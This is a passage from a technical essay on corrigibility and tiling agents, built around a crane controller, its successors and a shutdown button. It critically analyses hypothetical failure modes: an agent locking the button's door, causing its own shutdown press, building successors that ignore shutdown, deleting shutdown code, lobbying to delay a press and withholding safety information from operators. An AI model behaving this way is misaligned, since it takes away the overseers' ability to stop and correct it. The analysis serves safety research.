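This doesn't yet give A a reason to trust B, because a system can know its own beliefs perfectly and still be wrong about the world. A system could assign 0.9999 to "the brake cable will hold" without any information about the cable. It would be certain that its probability was about 0.9999, but the cable could still snap. To trust B, A needs to know that when B assigns 0.99 to an action's safety and takes the action, S holds about 99 percent of the time. This depends on B's probabilities, which B will form later and from different information than A has now.

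Actions that A is certain it won't take also pose a difficulty. The probability that S holds if A installs B is the probability of both divided by the probability that A installs B. If A is certain that it won't install B, this is zero divided by zero. The condition on P doesn't fix a value for it, so A might keep rejecting B because of an arbitrary number.

### A good bet that turns bad once someone offers it

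A proof that lowering the hook is safe remains valid whatever else A learns, including who found the proof and why. Logicians call such reasoning monotonic, and this property is why even a hostile suggester could work inside the sandbox. Probabilities lack it, since new information can lower them. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff raised this problem in their 2013 paper. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times out of ten, and A can't see it. An even bet on heads looks excellent to A, but if someone who can see the coin offers the bet only after it lands tails, A will lose every time.

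The same can happen with the button. Suppose the crane's brakes have a fault 1 percent of the time, and A can't detect it. A certain fast lift complies with S with probability 0.9999 if there is no fault, and with probability 0.5 if there is one. A calculates

0.99 × 0.9999 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.995

and the lift passes the threshold of 0.99. Now suppose that the suggester can detect the fault and proposes the lift only when the fault is present. A approves every proposal, and the lifts comply only half the time.

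A's arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't take into account that the suggester proposed the lift. To include this, A would need a model of the suggester, which the sandbox was supposed to make unnecessary. The designers could instead require a probability of 0.99 in every situation that A can't rule out. The fast lift would then fail the requirement, because it complies with probability 0.5 when the fault is present. This requirement is similar to requiring S for every possible series of coin tosses, and has a similar drawback in that one unlikely situation can block an otherwise good action.

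B can mislead A without being hostile if it searches through many options. Suppose B considers 10,000 designs for a new controller, only one of which obeys the button. B's test accepts the good design and wrongly accepts one bad design in a thousand. About ten bad designs then pass along with the good one, so a design that passes has only about a 9 percent chance of obeying, even though the test gives the right answer 99.9 percent of the time. If B instead required a proof from true axioms, it could search through any number of designs without this problem.

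So A can rely on B's probabilities only if they already take account of how B came to consider the action.

### A reasoner that learns to trust its later beliefs

Logical induction, a method that MIRI researchers published in 2016, achieves something close to this for a single reasoner. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a market in which the probability of a statement is the price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. Each day, a theorem prover produces new results, and traders, which are programs that run reasonably fast, buy and sell shares. The method sets prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money. A persistent pricing error that a fast program could detect would let some trader do so, and therefore such errors fade away in the long run.

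One consequence is a form of self-trust. Suppose the reasoner asks today how likely φ is, given that on some chosen later day it will assign φ a probability above 0.95. Roughly, its answer satisfies

P_today(φ | P_later(φ) > 0.95) ≳ 0.95

where ≳ means that any shortfall goes to zero as "today" moves further into the future. This is the probabilistic counterpart of the step from "B proves that the action is safe" to "the action is safe".

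The exact theorem allows for paradoxical sentences. Let φ be "on the later day, you will assign me less than 0.5". If the reasoner learns today that its later probability will be 0.5 or more, it should conclude that φ is false, whatever its later self believes. The theorem therefore uses a gradual cut-off instead of a sharp one, which gives little weight to later probabilities barely above the threshold. The reasoner can trust its later self in general and still expect to judge sentences like φ better than its later self will.

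A reasoner that uses logical induction can also approve controllers that a proof-based A has to reject. One such controller obeys the button unless it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is true, a program that searches for a violation of S by this controller will never find one. The reasoner then learns to assign almost zero probability to the search succeeding within a trillion steps, or any other computable number of steps, even if it never proves the conjecture. It learns in the same way to expect no contradiction in Peano arithmetic within any such limit, but its probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent, with no limit on proof length, never reaches 1.

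These guarantees concern only the long run, but A would be relying on them on a particular day. They don't give a date by which the shortfall in self-trust will be less than 0.001. As Demski and colleagues note, a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it hasn't had time to make them coherent. The self-trust theorem also compares one reasoner with itself at a later time, so it would apply to B only if B continued A's market.

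Researchers have used logical induction to show that an agent eventually trusts its own future choices. In one result, posted on an online forum, the agent comes to expect its choices over the next few steps to do at least as well as those of any rival program it can simulate quickly. The number of steps has to stay fixed. If each step offers two actions, looking ten steps ahead requires about a thousand approximate equalities to have settled, one for each possible history. If the agent looks further ahead each day, new equalities may keep being added before the old ones settle. The need to simulate the rival also conflicts with the Vingean principle, since A can't simulate a successor as capable as itself.

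### Agents that expect no gain from rewriting themselves

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a 2018 post that LessWrong lists under the pseudonym Diffractor, avoids long sequences of choices by looking only one step ahead. Its agent has a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. The agent chooses an action together with a successor program, and picks the pair with the highest expected utility, meaning the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. Diffractor argues that the agent will choose a successor that also maximizes expected utility, and so on forever, if four assumptions hold:

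- The agent expects the same utility from "I take whatever action I choose" as from the specific action that it will in fact choose.
- The environment is fair, so the result depends on the action and the successor, and not on which kind of program chose them.
- The agent's successor can work out what any rival program would do in time to do the same.
- The agent's present expectation, given the choice that it makes, equals what it expects its later self to expect given that choice.

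Suppose a rival program has a clever way of stacking containers. If B can work out the rival's next lift, B can make that lift itself and still be free to do something else afterwards, so A has no reason to install the rival instead. If B can't work out the next lift in time, A may do better by installing the rival. The assumption about later expectations lets A rely on this comparison before it knows what B will choose.

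Diffractor also described the argument's weaknesses. The proof assumes that the successor always picks the best option, so it fails if the successor sometimes tries actions that look worse. Learning agents usually have to do this now and then, because otherwise they have no good estimate of what those actions lead to. The proof also uses exact equalities, which logical induction achieves only in the limit. Diffractor hoped that looking one step ahead would keep the errors from building up, but didn't prove it, and didn't know how the agent would handle the procrastination paradox. In the comments on the post, Diffractor became less confident in the assumption about later expectations.

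The theorems in *Understanding Trust*, by Demski and colleagues, apply to a different kind of agent, one that follows updateless decision theory. It responds to its present observation in the way it would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. Such an agent should have little need to bind itself by rewriting its code, since it already acts as though it had made those commitments. In the version relevant here, the agent chooses each response separately, without knowing what its other responses will be.

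Suppose that A chooses an action at noon and another in the evening, and that one of its options at noon is to rewrite its evening response. The main theorem needs five assumptions:

- Limited self-modification: each rewrite fixes A's response to one other observation, such as "in the evening, lift the red container". The response that it fixes can't be another rewrite.
- Fine-grained fairness: rewriting is worth exactly as much as going through the same outward motions without changing anything, and then lifting the red container in the evening anyway.
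- Faith in joint argmax (the "argmax" is the option with the highest value): suppose A leaves the evening choice to a computation that looks for the best pair of noon and evening actions. A expects at least as much from this as from the best pair that it can name.
- Action coordination: A is certain that the evening action that looks best on its own is also the one that belongs to the best pair, when the noon action isn't a rewrite.
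- Knowledge of decision procedure: A is certain that it will choose by its usual rule, but needn't know which action the rule will pick.

Suppose A expects to move 70 containers if it rewrites its evening response. By fairness, it would also expect 70 if it only pretended to rewrite and then lifted the red container. The best pair of actions without a noon rewrite must have an expected total at least as high, say 80. By faith in joint argmax, A expects at least 80 if it leaves the evening choice to the joint computation. Action coordination means its usual rule will make the same evening choice, and A knows that it will follow that rule. A can therefore expect at least 80 from some noon action that leaves its code alone. In general, a rewrite can at most tie with the best alternative.

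Demski and colleagues call the limits on self-modification severe. They expect that future theorems can relax these limits but not remove them, because an agent can't learn how good a permanent change is if its consequences never end. They also consider faith in joint argmax too strong. It resembles knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, which comes close to violating the Vingean principle. The proof also requires the agent to form expectations about its own expectations. The framework by Christiano and colleagues could make sense of such expectations, but no computer can run it.

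### When the later choice is hard to predict

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* extends the theorem to agents that misjudge their later choices. Suppose A underestimates the result of leaving the evening choice to the joint computation by up to 3 containers. In the example, A might then expect only 77 containers from its best noon action without a rewrite. Because the argument's remaining steps are equalities, the error carries over unchanged, so a rewrite can look better than the best alternative by at most 3 containers. If action coordination and knowledge of the decision procedure also hold only approximately, with errors of 1 and 0.5, the three errors add and the limit becomes 4.5.

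The extension also gives conditions under which the average error over many rounds goes to zero. The agent's estimates must track the rewards it receives, and its probabilities must not contain a pattern that a fast trader could exploit. Further conditions concern how choices in different situations relate to each other. These are unnecessary if the agent commits to trying every combination of choices infinitely often, though less and less frequently.

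This commitment would be dangerous for S. If the agent can choose to keep running after a press, it will try that choice infinitely often. The designers would first have to remove that option, for example with a shutdown gate.

An average error that tends to zero also allows large individual errors. Suppose the error is 100 containers in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and zero in all other rounds. After a million rounds there have been a thousand errors and the average is only 0.1 containers, but the next error will be as large as the first. A shipping company could tolerate that, but even one such error may be too many for S if A uses that round to delete its shutdown code.

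The extended theorem still covers only an agent that changes one of its own responses and keeps the same reasoning system. A successor with its own reasoning system has its own probabilities, and the extension doesn't specify how the parent should compare those with the parent's probabilities. The theorem therefore doesn't cover A's decision to build B for the second crane.

Both theorems and Diffractor's argument concern what the agent expects by the standard of its own utility function, not whether it preserves a chosen property such as S. If that function counts only containers, the same reasoning applies to an agent that ignores the button, and such an agent has no reason to add shutdown code that would mean five fewer containers a day. The theorem by Demski and colleagues states only that the agent doesn't *strictly* prefer a rewrite, so an agent that already has shutdown code may still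 delete it if doing so makes no difference to expected utility.

One tiling researcher wrote in an online discussion that they had lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results could be strong enough, with solutions that looked less suspicious. They thought it better to prove that a system as a whole has certain safety properties, and that those properties tile, than to prove that every action is safe. For S, that would require a theorem that includes the button, either in the utility function or as a separate constraint.

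### How small risks add up

Even if A could trust B's probabilities completely, 0.99 would be a poor threshold for individual actions. If each of a thousand lifts complies with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that all comply is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The threshold has to apply to everything that follows from an action, including what later controllers do.

For the same reason, if each replacement controller has an independent 0.1 percent chance of ignoring the button, a series of a thousand replacements has about a 63 percent chance of including at least one that does.

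The total chance of failure can stay small, even over an endless line of replacements, if each replacement is safer than the one before. Suppose the first replacement has a 0.1 percent chance of failing, and the chance halves each time. The chances (0.1, 0.05, 0.025 percent and so on) never add up to more than 0.2 percent. The probability of at least one failure can't be greater than this sum, whether or not the failures are independent.

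Halving is a demanding schedule. The twentieth replacement may fail with a probability of only about 2 in a billion, and the thousandth with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁴, which no physical computer can achieve. A gentler schedule also works. If the chance of failure for replacement n is 0.1 percent divided by n², the sum stays below 0.17 percent, and the thousandth replacement may fail with a probability of one in a billion. Testing alone could hardly establish even that, because it would take about three billion independent trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a billion.

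Errors in trust add up in a similar way. Suppose A requires a probability of 0.99 that S holds, and B's probabilities may be too high by 0.001. B then has to require 0.991. If the same error can occur in each generation, B's successor has to require 0.992, and after ten generations the requirement reaches 1. This is a countdown like the one in the chains of theories, except that the margin for error shrinks instead of the theory weakening. If the possible error halves with each generation, the requirement never exceeds 0.992 and the line of successors can continue forever.

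Logical induction guarantees that the error in self-trust goes to zero, but this doesn't ensure that the total error across generations stays small. For example, an error of 0.001/n in generation n goes to zero, but the total passes 0.01 after about 12,000 generations.

The figure of 63 percent is based on the assumption that each replacement fails independently, but real controllers would have much in common. Suppose that all thousand rely on the same model of the yard, that there is a 0.1 percent chance that the model leaves out a computer, and that nothing else can go wrong. The chance of any failure in the whole line is then 0.1 percent, because the model is either right or wrong for all of them.

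Shared errors make backups less useful, however. Two brake systems that each fail with probability 0.1 percent will fail together once in a million cases if their failures are independent, but once in a thousand if the same design error causes both. Shared errors can also reduce how much the operators learn from experience. If failures are independent and equally likely at each replacement, 500 replacements without a failure suggest that the rate is below about 0.6 percent. But if every controller misreads the latch when the clock rolls over, and nobody has pressed the button at that moment, 500 successful replacements provide no evidence about the fault.

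A real yard would face both kinds of risk. Suppose the shared model has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, and each of a thousand replacements adds a risk of one in a million. The total risk is at most 0.2 percent. Proving every replacement correct could remove about half of it, but the engineers could reduce the other half only by checking the model against the yard.

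## Whether a utility-maximizing agent would want its successors to obey

So far, A has protected S because its designers wrote S into its criterion of action. An agent that only maximizes a utility function has no such rule. It may prove that controller B will obey the button and still install a different controller that won't, because that one moves more containers. To prevent this, its designers would need a utility function under which the obedient successor is also the better choice.

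Soares and colleagues list five requirements for such a function U. They write U_N for the agent's normal utility, which for A is the number of containers moved, and U_S for a utility that rewards a proper shutdown:

1. If someone presses the button, U gives the agent a reason to shut down.
2. U gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
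4. U gives the agent a reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

S covers what the first and fourth requirements are meant to achieve, but not the second and third.

### Compensating the agent for a press

The simplest design uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if someone does. Suppose A acts once, the operators then press the button or don't, and A acts again. A expects to move 1,000 containers if it keeps running, U_S gives 0 for a proper shutdown, and the chance of a press is 10 percent, so A's expected utility is 900. If A can lock the door to the button but would then move 50 fewer containers, locking it raises the expected utility to 950, so A locks it. If U_S gave 5,000 for a proper shutdown, A would instead try to provoke a press, perhaps by swinging a load over the walkway. A reward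 of 1,000 would balance the two cases today, but it would be too low once a busier shipping schedule doubled the number of containers A expected to move.

Utility indifference, a technique by Stuart Armstrong, recalculates the balance for every action. If A's first action is a, then after a press A receives U_S + f(a), where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

and E stands for the expected value. The first term pays A what it would have expected from running on. The second cancels whatever it expects from shutting down. After a press, A's expected utility is therefore

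E[U_S | press, a] + f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a]

which is also what it expects if nobody presses. The probability of a press no longer matters, so locking the door just wastes 50 containers. A still shuts down when someone presses, because by then its first action has settled f(a), and its second action can affect only U_S.

A builds its successors in its first action, but its evaluation of that action no longer includes U_S. Suppose A is writing B for the second crane, and reading the button slows B down enough that it moves one fewer container. U_S assigns −1,000,000 if a crane keeps swinging after a press.

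| | B reads the button | B ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses | 999 | 1,000 |
| U_S after a press | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Correction f | 999 | 1,001,000 |
| Total after a press | 999 | 1,000 |
| What A expects overall | 999 | 1,000 |

A writes the version of B that ignores the button. The million-point penalty has no effect because the correction adds the million points back. Theorem 6 of Soares and colleagues states the general result that the agent prefers the action with the higher expected normal utility, no matter how small the difference or how much worse that action makes the shutdown.

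The formula also leads A to press its own button. Suppose tomorrow's ship is equally likely to bring 1,000 containers or none, so A expects 500. A could build a mechanical arm that presses the button if the ship is empty. An unpressed button would then imply that the ship is full, and A's expectation would rise to 1,000. So A builds the arm, which violates the third requirement.

### How much obedience may cost

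The result in the table comes from a conflict between the fourth and fifth requirements, not from a mistake in the definition of f. If the fifth requirement means that A must act exactly like a U_N-maximizer until someone presses the button, A has to take the extra container, which the fourth requirement forbids. An agent can meet both requirements only when having obedient successors doesn't reduce U_N.

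A looser reading lets A give up some containers for obedience, but then the designers have to decide how many. Soares and colleagues warn against "at all costs" because the agent might spend enormous resources repeatedly verifying that it can shut down.

One possible solution is A's criterion of action, which puts proving S ahead of moving containers. A would give up any number of containers to prove S, but one proof is enough, so it has no reason to keep checking. A would still move more containers with the disobedient B, so it gains from any plan that satisfies the wording of S but keeps the cranes moving after a press, such as the drive unit that repeats its last lift. Soares and colleagues raise this objection to explicit penalties, including a penalty for building agents without shutdown buttons. They compare such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating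 element. They would prefer an agent that never looks for loopholes.

### A correction that protects the agent's own shutdown code

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, argues that part of the problem comes from the model used by Soares and colleagues, in which nothing in the world can change the agent's utility function. Holtman's model makes the function part of the world, so the agent can foresee what a rewritten version of itself would do.

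The correction after a press again adds the value of normal operation and subtracts the value of shutdown. But the amount it subtracts is what an agent with *intact* shutdown goals would earn from that point on. Suppose that normal operation is worth 1,000, that intact shutdown code earns 100 after a press, and that damaged code earns 40. Then A's totals after a press are:

- with intact code, 100 + 1,000 − 100 = 1,000
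- with damaged code, 40 + 1,000 − 100 = 940

A now loses 60 points if it damages the code and the button is then pressed. Holtman proves more generally that if a button press is possible and two actions are otherwise equivalent, the agent rejects the one that materially changes the shutdown part of its reward function.

Real choices are rarely otherwise equal. If there is a 10 percent chance that the button will be pressed, the expected loss is 6 points, so A would accept the damage in return for 7 extra containers. In Holtman's simulations of a car factory, the agent likewise refuses a bribe of four petrol cars to remove its correction term but accepts six. With an added penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function, it refuses 5,004 cars but accepts 5,006. A much larger penalty would lead the agent to divert resources to protecting its reward function from giant meteorites, and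 would let anyone who threatened to modify the function extort cars from it.

The correction doesn't stop A from building a separate controller, B, that ignores the button. With such a B, A would score badly after a press even if its own shutdown goals were intact. But the correction subtracts less when that score is lower, so A's corrected score stays the same. In one simulation, the agent can build a second assembly line with or without a stop function, for the same price, and the correction leaves it indifferent between them. When Holtman applied only 90 percent of the correction, the agent chose the line with the stop function, but it also began lobbying people to delay the press.

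Holtman's remedy is to add a second term. Until the button is pressed, this term deducts 10,000 points at every step where an agent with shutdown goals could no longer reach a minimum score. With the term added, the simulated agent builds the line that can stop, and it doesn't lobby. The term works only for harm that the shutdown reward measures. In Holtman's example, it doesn't penalize a subagent that builds only engines, because the shutdown reward counts whole cars.

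For subagents like that one, Holtman assumes that a capable agent will want helpers it can stop and redirect, since it can't be sure what it will need from them later. This is plausible, but a B that takes orders from A may still ignore the operators. So the part of the fourth requirement about separate subagents rests on an assumption. Holtman does prove that the agent follows its adjusted normal reward before the button is pressed and its shutdown reward afterward. The proof requires that the agent always preserves its reward function, and that the physical world doesn't react to which reward function the agent has.

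In a known yard, the designers could close the engine loophole by basing the shutdown reward on S itself, which counts every program in the family. They would still have to set the penalty higher than anything A could gain from a disobedient successor.

### Evaluating both cases regardless of what causes the press

A 2016 proposal by Taylor, called causal indifference, changes how the agent evaluates the two cases. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe it as considering the agent's utility under an intervention on the instruction. The agent asks what would happen if something outside its influence set the button to "pressed" or "not pressed". One simple version gives each action a the score

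0.9 × E[U_N | do(no press), a] + 0.1 × E[U_S | do(press), a]

where "do" marks an intervention. The weights are constants that the designers choose, so A can't change them by influencing the operators.

With the numbers from the table, the B that reads the button scores 0.9 × 999 = 899.1, and the B that ignores it scores 900 − 100,000 = −99,100, so A writes the obedient B. A gains nothing by locking the door, because the weights stay the same, or by building the arm, because setting the button to "not pressed" doesn't fill an empty ship.

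A would now give up containers to keep B obedient, so it doesn't meet the fifth requirement on the strict reading. It would give up at most 111,000. That limit depends on the weights and on the scale of U_S, which the designers have to choose.

Carey and Everitt report that causal indifference gives agents a reason to avoid building incorrigible subagents and to be prepared for a shutdown. It gives them no reason to keep people properly informed. If the second crane's brakes are wearing out, A has no reason to tell the operators, because its calculation ignores whether they would press the button if they knew.

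Carey and Everitt also prove that an agent benefits the human on average if it has a property they call shutdown instructability. The property has three parts: the agent shuts down whenever the human requests it, the human requests it whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, and stopping does no harm in expectation. Their definition of shutdown includes all subagents, so A fails the first part if it has built a disobedient B. The theorem assumes that successors obey but doesn't give A a reason to build obedient ones.

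### Five utilities in order of priority

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, claims to meet all five requirements, including the one about successors. The setting is a game in rounds. In each round, the agent can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to answer ON or OFF. It adds up five utilities:

- **Deference:** +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without permission or switching itself off.
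- **Switch access:** a penalty for any change in the probability that the off switch works, compared with doing nothing.
- **Truthfulness:** +1 if all its statements are true, −1 otherwise.
- **Low impact:** a penalty for changing a set of other measures, such as whether the power supply still works.
- **Task:** the ordinary goal, with a value between −B and B.

Each utility has a weight, and the weights α₁ to α₅ decrease with large enough gaps that no gain on the task can make up for a safety failure. For B = 1 and a low-impact penalty that is either 0 or 1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. An agent that waits then scores at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, while one that acts without permission scores at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. So in a single round, the best policy always waits, and similar comparisons show that it never lies and keeps its impact to a minimum. This holds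 however the human behaves, but it doesn't ensure a good outcome, because a careless human may approve something harmful.

Nayebi also proves that if some environments let the agent replace all its later rewards with a higher constant, no single reward function can meet the five requirements in every environment. This includes the weighted sum, which is itself a single reward function. The gaps between its weights make the safety parts outweigh the task, but not a constant larger than the whole sum. To protect against this, Nayebi hard-codes the values, and the version published for a 2026 workshop adds a low-impact measure that penalizes changing them.

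### Successors that obey by definition

In the game with many rounds, the agent can also start new agents with any code, network weights or prompt. Nayebi calls an agent corrigible only if all of these new agents are corrigible too. The main theorem ensures this by defining the command that starts a new agent so that it passes on the five utilities. In a January 2026 talk, Nayebi criticizes utility indifference for not preserving shutdown behaviour in successors. The five utilities avoid this problem because the rules of the game don't allow a successor without them.

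This resembles the shutdown gate that every controller has to copy, but the gate stops a planner's output whatever the planner is trying to do. Inherited utilities work only if the successor pursues them competently and estimates them correctly. That is easy to establish for an exact copy of A. But if B uses a new kind of neural network, it would need its own estimates of things like the probability that the off switch still works, and A would have to show that these estimates are right in situations neither controller has met. The theorem assumes this step, which the proof-based designs tried to justify.

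The theorem also counts the original agent's failures but not those of its successors. A failure is a round in which the agent acts without permission, switches itself off, lies or causes avoidable impact. For a line of a hundred controllers, the designers would have to find a separate bound for each one, based on that controller's own errors, and add these bounds together.

### How the error bound grows

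Real agents estimate their utilities imperfectly and plan imperfectly. For one round, Nayebi shows that the probability of a failure is at most

(ε_plan + 4ε_model) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

where the two ε's are the planning and estimation errors, and the Δ's are the margins by which waiting, telling the truth and avoiding impact win. With the weights above, the margins are 1, 3 and 1, so a combined error of 0.001 allows a failure probability of about 0.23 percent.

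For T rounds, let γ be the discount factor, meaning that each round counts γ times as much as the one before. The bound becomes

(ε_plan + 4ε_model/(1−γ)) × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1))

The last factor is there because a late failure hardly affects the discounted total, so a planner that is almost optimal overall can still fail badly in a late round. C is the sum of the terms 1/(Δ − ε₀), one for each margin, with

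ε₀ = 2B_max × γ/(1−γ)

B_max is the largest possible reward in one round, α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The constant ε₀ is an upper bound on how much a current choice can change the rewards of all later rounds. The proof requires every margin to be larger than ε₀.

That condition restricts γ severely. Δ₃ is at most α₄ and B_max is more than 4α₄, which already forces γ below 1/9. Using the first margin as well gives a stricter limit:

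1. Since Δ₃ > ε₀, α₄ is greater than ε₀, and so are α₃ and α₂.
2. Since Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ is greater than ε₀, α₁ is greater than α₃ + α₄/2 + ε₀/2, and therefore greater than 2ε₀.
3. B_max is therefore greater than 5ε₀, which equals 10B_max × γ/(1−γ). This is possible only if γ is below 1/11.

An agent with such a discount factor cares at most one-eleventh as much about the next round as about this one. Over ten rounds, the last factor in the bound is then at least 1 + 11 + … + 11⁹, or about 2.6 billion. To keep the bound below 1 percent, the combined error multiplied by C would have to be under four trillionths.

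The appendix to the July 2025 version gives a looser limit of 1/3. It raises α₄ until Δ₃ is large enough, but α₁, α₂ and α₃ must stay above α₄, so B_max rises faster than the appendix allows for. For larger discount factors γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards. But clipping also reduces what the agent can gain in the present round, so the argument can't work when γ is 1/2 or more, however the rewards are clipped.

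A better proof might allow more patient agents, but it wouldn't remove all of the difficulty. Suppose that, with the weights above, γ = 0.9 and ten rounds, the operators are about to answer OFF, and that A could remove what worries them by acting without permission, after which they would approve everything. Ignoring the task, waiting earns 11 points now, and the unauthorized action earns −11 at worst. But each later round in which A is running and waits for permission earns 7 points for deference. If a stopped agent earns nothing for deference, as the definition suggests, those nine rounds are worth about 39 points today. That is more than A loses now, which is at most 22, so the reward for asking permission gives A a reason to avoid being switched off. The task utility is too small to change this.

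Two further guarantees in the theorem are weak. The first concerns a meter of lost human control that runs from 0 to 1. If no failure occurs, the probability that the meter ever exceeds λ is at most exp(−λ²/2T), but for ten rounds this bound is never below 95 percent. The second guarantees that the agent does more good than an immediate shutdown would, if the expected task utility in the worst safe round is at least B. But B is also the maximum, so every safe round would have to be perfect, and the formula then allows no error.

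### Checking an altered agent

Nayebi also shows that once an attacker has overwritten an agent's values, no program can decide, for every such agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Given any program P, one can build an agent that runs P and violates corrigibility if and only if P halts, so a general test would solve the halting problem. Proofs about particular agents remain possible, as with the result of Moser and colleagues about gates.

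An extension covers checkers that can consult the records of oversight methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge. Nayebi places the set of agents that misbehave at the Π level of the logical hierarchy, but the formula in the proof describes the agents that never misbehave. The formula agrees with S, which is a Π1 statement.

As a practical alternative, Nayebi proposes checking only a limited number of steps and claims that a fast randomized test can decide whether the probability of a violation within those steps is exactly zero. The test runs many simulations, adds noise to each result to protect private data, and returns "safe" if the average is below 1/4.

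Such a test can't establish a probability of exactly zero. A controller that ignores the button in one simulation out of ten averages about 0.1 and passes. A lower threshold and more simulations would help, but even if no run fails, the results only put an upper limit on the failure rate.

A cleverer way of sampling probably wouldn't save the claim either. Suppose a controller tosses 100 coins, reads them as true-or-false values for the 100 variables of a logical formula, and ignores the button only if they make the formula true. The probability of a violation is zero exactly when no combination of values makes the formula true. If just one combination does, the probability is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and no feasible number of simulations would reveal it. A fast randomized test for whether the probability is exactly zero would therefore also determine whether any given formula can be true, and nobody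 knows of a randomized test that does this in polynomial time.

Sampling can quickly separate controllers that never fail within the limit from those that fail often. Nayebi recommends repeating such audits, much as Moser and colleagues do for their tests. For a controller with readable code, a proof like the one for the shutdown flag can show more than sampling can.
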